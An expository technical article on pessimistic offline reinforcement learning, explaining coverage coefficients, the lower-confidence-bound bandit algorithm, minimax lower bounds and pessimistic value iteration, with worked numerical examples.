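# Coverage limits of pessimistic offline reinforcement learning when the best behavior lies outside the data

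## What does a fixed dataset tell a learner, and what does coverage mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act in an environment to earn the most reward over time. In its usual form, called online, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions itself and has to work out how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results.

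Trial and error suits simulated environments, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that many intended uses have no adequate simulator, because patients, students or customers are part of the environment. An online algorithm would try its early, poor decisions on real people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a central bank cannot experiment with interest rates. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds autonomous driving, where experiments endanger other road users, and industrial control, where they can wreck expensive equipment. All these fields already have records of ordinary operation, which a company or hospital can log without changing how it makes decisions.

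The drawback of a fixed dataset is that it shows only what somebody did. Pessimistic methods deal with this by scoring each option by a lower bound on its value, and theorists have proved that these methods do nearly as well as any policy the data covers well. This guarantee depends on the exact definition of "covers".

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest decision problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has one situation and a set of A actions, or arms. Each arm a gives a noisy reward with an unknown mean r(a), and the aim is to choose the arm a* with the highest mean. An offline dataset for a bandit is a list of N entries, each recording which arm somebody chose and the reward it gave. The data distribution μ(a) is the probability that an entry records arm a. If the learner chooses arm â, its suboptimality is r(a*) − r(â), the mean reward lost by not choosing the best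 arm.

A contextual bandit adds a state, which the learner observes before it chooses. A doctor who sees a series of unrelated patients faces roughly this problem, because the right drug depends on the patient's condition, but the choice for one patient doesn't affect who comes in next. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) treats logged student interactions as a contextual bandit, with each student's estimated proficiency as the state.

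Often an action also changes what happens afterwards. A drug alters the patient's health next month, and a turn of the wheel puts the car somewhere else. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build from five parts:

- a set of states s, such as the position of a vehicle or the health of a patient;
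- a set of actions a, such as a direction of travel or a choice of medication;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which say how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which future rewards lose weight with every step.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10. Some formulations drop the discount and end the process after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. With γ = 0, a Markov decision process becomes a contextual bandit, and if it also has only one state, it becomes an ordinary bandit.

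A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that the policy collects on average from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … | s_0 = s].

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a first in state s and following π from the second step onwards, so it can be used to compare the actions available in one state. Some policy π* achieves the highest possible value in every state, and at least one such optimal policy is deterministic. The learner aims to find a policy whose value is close to that of π*, or at least to that of another chosen policy, called the comparator.

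### The behavior policy and distribution shift

An offline dataset for a Markov decision process consists of entries (s, a, r, s′), where s is a state, a is the action taken there, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The policy that chose the actions is called the behavior policy. It may be a mixture of policies, such as those of several hundred doctors or successive versions of a website. Most proofs assume that the pairs (s, a) are drawn independently from a data distribution μ(s, a). This is a simplification, since real logs contain whole runs in which each step depends on the one before.

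A learner can use such entries to estimate the reward and transition probabilities of every pair that occurs often. For a pair that never occurs, it has no data to average. Chen and colleagues' standard estimator then assigns equal probability to all next states. These values have no basis in the data and serve only to make the probabilities form a valid distribution.

Gaps in the dataset matter mainly because a policy that improves on the behavior policy must sometimes act differently, which also leads it to different states. This mismatch between the data and the situations that a new policy creates is called distribution shift. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the usual problem, which is that the behavior policy rarely visits some of the state-action pairs that the optimal policy needs.

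The distribution of states can drift even when the policy stays the same. In the student logs, later rounds include only the students who kept going, who may be more motivated or more able. Their longer histories also make estimates of their proficiency more precise, so the recorded values spread out from round to round. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* corrects for this by weighting each entry by the frequency of its state in a reference population divided by that state's frequency in the entry's round.

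The number of entries in a dataset does not show whether the recorded state omits something important. A doctor may have withheld a drug because a patient looked frail, and frailty may not be recorded. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) observes that none of the current offline methods removes the need to ask why the historical action was chosen and which variables are missing. Coverage theory assumes the recorded state is complete and addresses only whether there are enough entries in the right places.

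### Measuring coverage

To compare a policy with a dataset, one needs the policy's own pattern of visits. The occupancy d^π(s, a) gives it:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + …].

Here the probabilities describe a run under policy π, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs add up to one. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy takes one action in the starting state, which leads to a second state where the policy waits forever. The first state-action pair has an occupancy of 0.1 and the second has 0.9.

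Occupancy counts visits to state-action pairs, regardless of which runs they occurred in. Jiang and Xie show why counting pairs is better than counting complete runs, using a process with one state and two actions in which the behavior policy flips a fair coin at each of 20 steps. The probability that a run chooses the first action every time is less than one in a million, so a method that looks for complete runs matching the policy "always choose the first action" will find almost none. Yet 1,000 runs contain 20,000 decisions, about 10,000 for each action, which is plenty to evaluate both. An offline learner can therefore construct a policy that no run in the log followed from start to finish. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, warns that without further interaction no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviors in its dataset. Che has in mind large problems in which knowing the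 value of one policy reveals nothing about another. In the coin-flipping example, the warning is too strong if "behavior" means a complete run, but fair if it means the state-action pairs in the log.

The standard measure of coverage divides occupancy by the data distribution and takes the worst case over all pairs:

C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

This is the single-policy concentrability of π, and C* denotes its value for the optimal policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) based their analysis of pessimistic methods on it in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. By convention, 0/0 counts as zero, so a pair that the policy never uses doesn't raise the coefficient, and a positive number divided by zero counts as infinity. The coefficient cannot fall below 1, because occupancies and data shares both add up to one, so the data share cannot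 exceed the occupancy at every pair. A coefficient of 1 means that the data has the same distribution as the policy's visits. For the optimal policy, this is expert data, and copying the expert may be enough.

In a bandit, a policy that always chooses arm a has an occupancy of 1 on that arm, so the formula reduces to C^π = 1/μ(a), where μ(a) is the share of the data from that arm. The table gives three cases for a log of 10,000 entries and reward noise with standard deviation 1.

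| Share of the data on the chosen arm | C^π | Expected entries for that arm | Standard error of its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 20 | 500 | 0.045 |
| 0% | infinite | 0 | no estimate |

The coefficient divides the effective size of the dataset, so N entries give as much information about the arm in question as N/C^π entries on that arm alone. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 20 makes the estimate about three times less precise, and ten times as much data restores the precision. If the arm's share of the data is zero, more data from the same source does not help.

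With several states, the largest ratio can come from a state-action pair that the policy rarely visits. If the first pair of the two-state policy above makes up 1% of the data and the second makes up 60%, the ratios are 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so C^π is 10. If the first pair is missing, C^π is infinite, even though the data covers 90% of the policy's occupancy very well. The coefficient shows that there is a gap, but not how much reward depends on it.

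### Covering one policy or all of them

Early proofs about offline learning assumed a bound on C^π for every policy at once, a much stronger condition than a finite C*. This condition is known as all-policy coverage. The older algorithms need it because they estimate the value of each policy and choose the one with the highest estimate. A bad estimate for any policy can make them choose the wrong one, so the data has to cover every policy well.

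Requiring coverage of all policies can be wasteful even in a bandit. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes one with two arms in which the behavior policy mostly chooses the good arm. If the good arm gets 99.9% of the data, for example, its coefficient is about 1.001, close to the ideal of 1, and a good policy should be easy to find. But the bad arm has a coefficient of 1,000, and a guarantee based on all-policy coverage has to use that figure. The guarantee gets weaker as the behavior policy avoids the bad arm more consistently.

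In problems with many steps, all-policy coverage can be unattainable no matter how one collects the data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) proves this with a tree. A run starts at the root, each of its H steps offers A actions, and each action always leads to a new branch. There are A^H complete paths, and for each path there is a policy that always follows it. Under any data distribution, the shares of the A^H possible final moves add up to at most one, so at least one of these moves has a share of no more than 1/A^H. The policy that heads for that move makes it with probability 1 at the last step, so the ratio of the move's probability under the policy to its share of the data is at least A^H.

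With two actions and 20 steps, the bound is 1,048,576. Chen and Jiang measure a policy's visits at a single step, whereas occupancy averages them over the whole run. Averaging could lower the bound by at most a factor of H, so the bound would still grow exponentially.

A learner can easily fail when its data leave out the important actions, which Chen and Jiang call a trivial failure. In their tree, a learner fails even with the most favorable data available. Every path ends in a reward that is 1 with probability 1/2, except for one path where the probability is 1/2 + ε. The difficulty comes from the environment, since finding that path takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples even for an algorithm that can choose where to sample.

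Chen and Jiang also show that some environments are easier to cover. When a small number of hidden situations generates everything the learner observes, some data distribution covers all policies with a coefficient equal to the number of hidden situations times the number of actions. Such a distribution exists in principle, but nobody can collect data from it once the dataset is fixed. In Go, to use Che's example, almost every position is reachable under some policy, and a dataset spread evenly over all of them would have to be impossibly large.

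Covering a single policy requires far less of the data. If one run in 20 follows the best path through the tree, and occupancy and data both count steps over whole runs, the coefficient of that path is 20 for any A and H. Data from human drivers, for example, covers competent driving well but includes few of the many strange things a car could do. Pessimistic methods can work with such data because their guarantees depend on the coefficient of the comparator alone.

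Usually nobody can check whether C* is finite. A policy's occupancy depends on unknown transition probabilities, so C^π is generally inaccessible outside the bandit case, as Jiang and Xie note. An analyst can list the actions missing from a log, but the log does not show whether the optimal policy would use one of them. For example, a hospital's files may contain no patient who received a certain combination of drugs. C* is infinite if that combination is the best treatment, while its absence does no harm if it is useless, and the files would be the same in both cases.

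When C* is infinite, an error bound that grows with C* guarantees nothing about the optimal policy. The data may still cover other policies. And if the learner has grounds to assume that the missing action resembles recorded ones, coverage of their shared features can replace coverage of the action itself. The remaining questions are how close a learner can come to the best behavior when the data doesn't contain it, and how much of the shortfall is due to the data and how much to pessimism.

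## Why subtract uncertainty from an estimated value?

A greedy rule averages each action's recorded rewards and chooses the action with the highest average. This works well when every action has many entries in the dataset. When some actions have only a few, the rule tends to choose one whose few recorded rewards happened to be good. A pessimistic method makes this mistake less likely by subtracting a penalty from each average, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer entries.

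### When the highest average is luck

Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bandit whose best action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 1/4. Suppose nearly all the data comes from the best action and one inferior action appears just once. With probability 1/4, the inferior action's recorded reward is 1. The greedy rule then picks that action and averages 1/4 less reward per choice than the best action would give. If ten inferior actions appear once each, the probability that at least one has a recorded reward of 1 is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%.

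More entries for the best action would not help, because its average is already exact. Chen and colleagues show that the problem remains when both actions are noisy. Their bandit has two actions with mean rewards 1 and 0 and noise with standard deviation 1, and the worse action again has a single entry. The greedy rule's expected loss is at least 0.075 however often the better action appears. A direct calculation gives about 0.16 for a long log, which is the probability that one noisy reward with mean 0 exceeds 1.

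For any fixed bandit whose behavior policy gives every action some probability, even rare actions appear more than once in a large enough dataset, and the greedy rule eventually finds the best action. But the dataset size this requires varies by bandit and has no upper bound. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any loss ε below 0.3 and any dataset size N of at least 500, there is a bandit with C* of at most 1.1 on which the greedy rule loses at least ε on average.

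The proof uses a different bandit, with N³ actions. The best action gets 91% of the data and always pays the same amount. The remaining 9% is spread over the other actions, and since there are about 125 million of them when N is 500, hardly any appears twice. Each of these pays 5% more than the best action half the time and nothing the other half, so its true mean is only a little over half that of the best action. A few dozen of them appear in the dataset, almost certainly including at least one with the higher payment, and the greedy rule chooses it. A large dataset of close to expert quality therefore doesn't guarantee that the greedy rule will perform well.

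### The lower confidence bound algorithm

How much to subtract depends on how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this distance for n independent rewards between 0 and 1. In the form that Jiang and Xie use, the average is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where log is the natural logarithm and δ is a small probability of error that the analyst chooses.

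A learner that compares many actions needs all the averages to be accurate at once. If an action's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, its chance of averaging 0.8 or more over ten trials is 5.5%. Among 100 such actions, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one average is inaccurate is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so allowing each of the |A| actions an error probability of δ/|A| keeps the total at δ or less.

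This gives the lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm, which Rashidinejad and colleagues write as follows:

1. Count the entries N(a) for each action a.
2. If N(a) is positive, compute the average reward r̂(a) and the penalty b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ)/(2N(a))).
3. If N(a) is zero, set r̂(a) = 0 and b(a) = 1.
4. Choose the action â with the highest lower bound r̂(a) − b(a).

Halving a penalty takes four times as many entries. The number of actions matters much less. With δ = 0.05, going from 3 actions to 3,000 raises every penalty by only 56%.

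Step 3 gives an untried action a lower bound of −1, although a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a mean below 0. This makes untried actions rank below any action with a reasonable number of entries. But the formula in step 2 can exceed 1 for an action with one or two entries, so an action tried once with a reward of 0 can score below an untried action. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) still uses the same two values, in an algorithm that also keeps its policy close to a reference policy.

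The standard method for online bandits, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds the penalty to the average instead of subtracting it, so it favors actions it has little data on. If such an action turns out to be bad, the algorithm sees this in the next few rewards and switches to another. An offline learner has to choose without seeing those rewards.

### Why only the comparator's uncertainty matters

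Suppose that every average is within its penalty of the true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Take any action a as the comparator. Three inequalities then bound the loss from choosing â:

1. r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) = [r̂(a) − b(a)] + 2b(a), since a's mean is at most its average plus its penalty.
2. r̂(a) − b(a) ≤ r̂(â) − b(â), since â has the highest lower bound.
3. r̂(â) − b(â) ≤ r(â), since â's mean is at least its average minus its penalty.

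Together they give r(a) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a). The loss is at most twice the comparator's penalty, so the bound depends only on the comparator's uncertainty, not on that of the chosen action or any other.

The same argument gives weaker guarantees for the other rules. Greedy selection ensures only that r̂(a) ≤ r̂(â), so its loss bound is b(a) + b(â). The term b(â) can be very large, because rarely tried actions are the most likely to have extreme averages by chance. For UCB the bound is 2b(â), which is small only if the chosen action has many entries. LCB removes the term b(â) by subtracting each action's uncertainty from its estimated value before comparing actions.

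To express the bound in terms of coverage, one needs to know how often the comparator appears. On average, the optimal action a* has N/C* entries. The actual number is at least half of that, except with probability at most exp(−N/(8C*)), which is no more than δ once N ≥ 8C* log(1/δ). Putting N/(2C*) entries into the penalty formula gives the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues:

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2√(C* log(2|A|/δ)/N), with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

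The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 10,000 entries, three actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.06 when C* is 2 and 0.20 when C* is 20. The algorithm doesn't require the value of C*, which appears only in the analysis.

The proof does not require the comparator to be optimal. For a policy π that always takes the same action, the bound holds with C^π in place of C*. The bound holds for all actions at once, so the learner's loss against the best action is at most the minimum over actions a of Δ(a) + 2b(a), where Δ(a) is how far a falls short of the best action. If the best action has few entries but a slightly worse one has many, the guarantee is nearly as good as if the best action had many.

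In the bandit with N³ actions, the best action gets a penalty of about 0.16 with 500 entries and δ = 0.05. Each action that appears once gets a penalty of about 3.3, which rules it out whatever its observed reward. The enormous number of actions does little harm because it enters the penalty through a logarithm.

The comparator can also be the behavior policy, which mixes several actions. This comparison matters in practice because the behavior policy is often the one already in use, and a replacement should not do worse. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) bounds LCB's loss against the behavior policy by the sum of the square roots of the action counts, divided by N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Rare actions contribute little to this sum. UCB's loss against the same policy can be as large as one over the square root of the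 smallest count, so a single rarely tried action is enough to make its guarantee very weak.

### A worked example

Suppose a log contains 1,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and 10 trials of action B, with an average of 0.80. Action C has no trials, and its true mean, unknown to the learner, is 0.95. With three actions and δ = 0.05, log(2|A|/δ) is log(120), or about 4.79.

| Action | Trials | Average | Penalty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
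|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.551 | 0.649 |
| B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.489 | 0.311 | 1.289 |
| C | 0 | 0, by convention | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The greedy rule and UCB both choose B. LCB chooses A because A's mean is very probably at least 0.551, while B's ten trials are compatible with a mean as low as 0.311. This doesn't show that B is worse than A. B's interval covers all of A's, and B may well be the better action.

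If B's average stayed at 0.80, B would overtake A at 39 trials, or at 62 with a more cautious δ of 0.001. Relaxing δ cannot change the decision at ten trials, because even at δ = 1, which gives no confidence at all, A's lower bound is 0.570 and B's is 0.501.

The three-line proof bounds the loss at about 0.11 relative to the behavior policy, which chose A in 99% of the entries. Relative to B, the bound is 2 × 0.489, or 0.98, which is nearly useless. If the averages of A and B equal their true means, choosing A loses 0.20 compared with B and 0.35 compared with C. With about 29 more trials of B, LCB would choose B over A. LCB would never choose C, however many more trials of A and B were added, and no other method could learn C's value from such a log without some assumption that connects C to the other actions.

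### Is any method better?

For a C* of 2 or more, LCB is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than that factor. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this with two bandits that produce almost the same data. In both, the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The second action makes up a share 1/C* of the data, and its mean reward is slightly above 1/2 in one bandit and slightly below it in the other. In a dataset of N entries, only about N/C* help the learner tell the bandits apart. With 10,000 entries and a C* of 20, the learner has 500 such entries and a standard error of about 0.022, so a difference of 0.02 is too small to detect reliably. Whatever the learner chooses, it will often be wrong in one of the two bandits. The unavoidable loss is of order √(C*/N), which matches LCB's bound apart from the logarithm.

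The proof breaks down when C* is below 2. The optimal action then has more than half of the data, and a learner that knows this can find it without using the rewards, by choosing the most frequent action. This is a basic form of imitation learning. The choice can be wrong only if the optimal action happens to make up half of the entries or fewer, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N. At a C* of 1.5, the result of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives a bound of about exp(−0.059N) on the expected loss, which is 0.003 for 100 entries. With two actions and δ = 0.05, LCB's bound is 0.51 for 100 entries and 0.05 for 10,000.

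This advantage comes entirely from trusting whoever produced the data. When C* is above 2, the most frequent action may be a bad one, and counting more entries will only confirm that it is the most frequent. It is hard to know which case applies. The example log, with 99% of its entries on A, looks like the work of an expert, and C* would be 1.01 if A were the best action. But the best action is C, so C* is infinite.

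LCB can be made to behave more like imitation by increasing L in its penalty, √(L/N(a)), where L = log(2|A|/δ)/2. LCB becomes the greedy rule as L shrinks to zero, and it picks the most frequent action as L grows without limit, because the penalties then outweigh the averages. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no intermediate value of L does well both below and above a C* of 2, using one bandit with a C* of 1.5 and another with a C* of 6.

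In the bandit with a C* of 1.5, the optimal action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives a reward of 1 slightly less than half the time. LCB chooses the inferior action when its observed rewards happen to be high enough to outweigh its penalty. L must grow as a power of N to make this error exponentially rare, as it is for the most-frequent rule.

A large L makes LCB perform worse in the bandit with a C* of 6, where the optimal action has one sixth of the data and a slightly worse action with a constant reward has the rest. The penalties are about 2.4√(L/N) for the optimal action and 1.1√(L/N) for the worse one. If the optimal action's advantage is smaller than the difference between these penalties, LCB usually picks the wrong action. Its loss is therefore of order √(L/N), which shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate if L grows like a power of N. The usual setting, δ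 = 1/N, makes L grow only logarithmically. This is nearly ideal when C* is 2 or more, but it sacrifices the exponential rate that is possible when C* is below 2.

This defect matters little for most purposes. Below a C* of 2, LCB still has its ordinary guarantee, and a learner rarely has independent evidence that the best action makes up most of the log. The defect is also specific to the single-state bandit, since Rashidinejad and colleagues find that LCB is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every C* in contextual bandits with at least two states.

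### A different worst case

The case for LCB over the greedy rule depends on holding C* fixed. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead fix the number of entries for each action and let any action be the best. By that standard, the greedy rule, UCB and LCB are all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, because the worst case now includes bandits whose best action has the fewest entries, and no rule can do well on those. Sentenac and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues. A bound on C* guarantees the best action a certain share of the data, and LCB has its advantage under that condition.

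The better rule then depends on which actions have few entries in the log. LCB does well if at least one good action has many entries. UCB does well if all the bad actions have many entries, because it can then rule them out. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. LCB performed better when the behavior policy mostly chose the best or a nearly best action, and UCB performed better when the nearly best actions had only a few entries.

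If a random subset of the actions has unlimited data and every other action has one entry, LCB has the better bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of actions. For 100 actions, that is at least 99%. In real logs, the actions with plenty of data are not a random subset. A company or hospital is more likely to have neglected bad actions than good ones, which also favors LCB, but if it has neglected the good ones, LCB will continue to neglect them.

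### When every action has too few entries

LCB's advantage over the greedy rule comes from differences in how much data each action has. If every action has the same number of entries, every penalty is the same and both rules make the same choice. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) describes a bandit with 10,000 actions and one entry for each. The good half of the actions have rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the bad half have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each penalty is about 2.5, so the lower bounds are useless, and the guarantee applies only when there are at least 24 entries per action.

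LCB will also almost certainly choose a bad action, with a mean reward of 0, because it picks the action with the highest single reward. No good action can give a reward above 1.5, but about seven of the 5,000 bad actions will do so by chance.

A policy that picks one of the 10,000 actions at random earns about 0.5 on average. Its value can be estimated precisely because the noise in 10,000 separate rewards mostly cancels out, even though the same dataset contains almost no information about any single action. Zhang and colleagues calculate with 90% confidence that the policy's value is at least 0.488.

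Their own algorithm uses this. It starts from a mixture close to the behavior policy and looks for a better one nearby, allowing larger changes only where the data supports them. The pessimism applies to the estimated improvement over the starting mixture, so the learner does not have to determine each action's value separately. On the hardest problems the algorithm needs about as much data as LCB, and when entries are very scarce it can need far less.

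## How does the penalty work when decisions follow one another?

In a bandit, a lucky average misleads the learner about a single action. In a Markov decision process, the error spreads because an action's value includes the value of the states it leads to. A greedy learner that overrates a rarely tried action also overrates the state where that action is available, and then every earlier action that leads to that state. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, limit this with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which subtracts a penalty from the value estimate at each step of the calculation.

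### Working backward from the last step

PEVI applies to processes that end after H steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a run can collect at most H − h + 1 from step h onwards. The calculation rests on the Bellman update, which turns the values V of the next states into the value of an action now:

(B_h V)(s, a) = E[r_h + V(s_{h+1}) | s_h = s, a_h = a].

A learner that knew the rewards and transition probabilities could start at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and apply the update backward to find the optimal policy. An offline learner has to estimate each update from recorded runs. PEVI does so as follows:

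1. Set V̂_{H+1} to 0 in every state, because no reward follows the last step, and start with h = H.
2. Estimate the Bellman update for each pair (s, a). In a small problem, this means averaging r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) over the runs that took action a in state s at step h. The result is (B̂_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a).
3. Subtract the penalty Γ_h(s, a).
4. Truncate the result to the possible range, by raising negative numbers to 0 and lowering anything above H − h + 1 to that limit. This gives the score Q̂_h(s, a).
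5. In each state, let the learned policy π̂_h choose the action with the highest score, and let V̂_h(s) be that score.
6. Go back one step and repeat from line 2, until h = 1 is done.

The values V̂_{h+1} include the penalties of all later steps, so an action that appears thousands of times in the data can still score badly if it leads to a state where every good action is rare. A state-action pair that never appears in the data gets a penalty large enough to lower its score to 0, the lowest possible value. If every action in a state scores 0, PEVI has no basis for choosing among them.

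The proof needs only one property of the penalty. Γ is an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|(B̂_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a) − (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a)| ≤ Γ_h(s, a) for all s, a and h at once.

Both terms on the left use the estimated values V̂_{h+1}, so Γ only has to cover the error of a single update, not the errors accumulated over later steps. In a small problem, Hoeffding's inequality suggests a penalty of order H/√N_h(s, a), ignoring logarithms, where N_h(s, a) is the number of runs with the pair (s, a) at step h. The factor H appears because r_h + V̂_{h+1} can be as large as H. For problems where actions share features, Jin and colleagues use the same definition to derive a different formula.

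Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the function being averaged doesn't depend on the data, but PEVI computes V̂_{h+1} from the same runs. One remedy is to make the penalty large enough for every function that V̂_{h+1} could be. Another is to use a separate part of the data for each step. Rashidinejad and colleagues do the second in a similar algorithm, which reduces the penalty by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states.

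Jin and colleagues require only that the dataset is "compliant", meaning that the recorded rewards and next states follow the process's own probabilities, given the recorded state and action. They assume nothing about coverage, and the people who collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even by adapting to earlier runs. But the data may not be compliant if actions were chosen for unrecorded reasons, such as a patient's frailty.

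### Where the loss comes from

The analysis of PEVI starts from the error in each score:

ι_h(s, a) = (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a) − Q̂_h(s, a).

A positive ι means that the score is lower than a correct update would make it. Jin and colleagues show that the suboptimality of the learned policy is exactly the sum of three parts:

- Spurious correlation, −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h], is the total by which the scores overrate the learned policy along its own runs.
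- Intrinsic uncertainty, Σ_h E_π*[ι_h], is the total by which the scores underrate the optimal policy's actions along the optimal policy's runs.
- Optimization error, Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h, π*_h(s_h)) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂_h(s_h))], is the total by which the optimal actions outscore the chosen ones.

This follows from comparing both policies' values with the estimate V̂_1. The learned policy's score in a state is a correct update of V̂_{h+1} minus ι_h, while its true value is a correct update of its own later value. The gap between score and value at step h is therefore −ι_h plus the average gap at step h + 1, and summing over all steps gives the spurious correlation. The same calculation along the optimal policy's runs gives the intrinsic uncertainty, plus a correction at each step because V̂_h is the score of the learned policy's action, not the optimal policy's. These corrections add up to the optimization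 error.

The optimization error is never positive, because PEVI always chooses the action with the highest score. The intrinsic uncertainty depends on how much data covers the optimal policy's path. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, so it isn't selected because of errors that happen to make it look good.

The spurious correlation is harder to control because the learned policy and the errors come from the same data. It is the multi-step form of a problem in bandits, where a greedy learner picks an action whose average reward in the data is high by chance.

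Pessimism removes this part of the loss. Suppose that Γ covers all the update errors, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Before truncation, ι_h(s, a) equals Γ_h(s, a) plus an update error between −Γ_h(s, a) and Γ_h(s, a), so

0 ≤ ι_h(s, a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s, a).

Truncation doesn't upset this. Raising a negative score to 0 cannot overrate an action, because no true value is below 0, and the upper limit never comes into play, because the penalized score is already below a correct update. With ι never negative, the spurious correlation is at most 0. The intrinsic uncertainty is at most twice the penalties that the optimal policy meets on average. This leaves

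V*_1(s) − V^π̂_1(s) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

With H = 1, this is the bandit bound of 2b(a). As in a bandit, a greedy learner's bound would also include the uncertainty along the learned policy's own runs.

The derivation also shows that PEVI's own value estimate, V̂_1, is very probably no higher than the learned policy's true value. As in a bandit, any other comparator policy can replace π*, with the penalties averaged over that policy's runs.

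If the transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy follows a single path, and the bound contains only the penalties on that path. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property, because the guarantee adapts to the optimal path even though the learner doesn't know which path that is. The learned policy can also be much better than the behavior policy, even if most of the recorded runs took a poor action, because the number of those runs doesn't affect the penalties on the optimal path or the guarantee.

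### A two-step example

Suppose a run has two steps, with a reward only at the second. At the start the learner chooses Left or Right. Left leads to a state with a single action, whose average reward is 0.5. Right leads to a state with two actions, whose average rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. Of the 500 runs in the log, 400 went Left and 100 went Right, but only 4 of those 100 then included the better action. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty be 1/√N.

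| Path | Second-step entries | Score at the second step | First-step entries | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 400 | 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 |
| Right, then the better action | 4 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 100 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| The same, with more data | 25 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |

With 4 entries for the better action, PEVI chooses Left, which loses 0.40 if the averages are correct. The guarantee bounds the loss relative to Right by 2 × (0.10 + 0.50) = 1.2, which is uninformative because no run can earn that much. The bound relative to Left is 0.2. With 25 entries, PEVI chooses Right by a comfortable margin, and 7 would be enough.

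It matters where the extra data falls. If many more runs went Right and then took the poor action, the first-step penalty would shrink toward zero, but Right's score would approach 0.40 and stay just below Left's, even if Left gained no new data. The shortage is at the second step, and only more data there can make up for it.

The coverage coefficients show the same shortage. Half of each policy's occupancy falls on each step, and the log has 1,000 entries over both steps, so C^π is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for Left and 0.5/0.004 = 125 for Right followed by the better action. With 25 entries, Right's coefficient drops to 20.

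### From penalties to rates

The bound in terms of Γ is specific to one dataset. To see how fast the loss shrinks as data accumulates, one can express the penalties through C*. A pair that the optimal policy uses has about N × μ(s, a) entries, which is at least N × d*(s, a)/C*, where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy. Averaging 1/√(number of entries) over the optimal policy's visits then gives at most

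Σ_s d*(s) × √(C*/(N d*(s))) = √(C*/N) × Σ_s √d*(s) ≤ √(S C*/N).

The last step holds because the square roots of S shares that add up to 1 can sum to at most √S. The number of states therefore affects the bound in the same way as C*, so ten times as many states may require ten times as much data.

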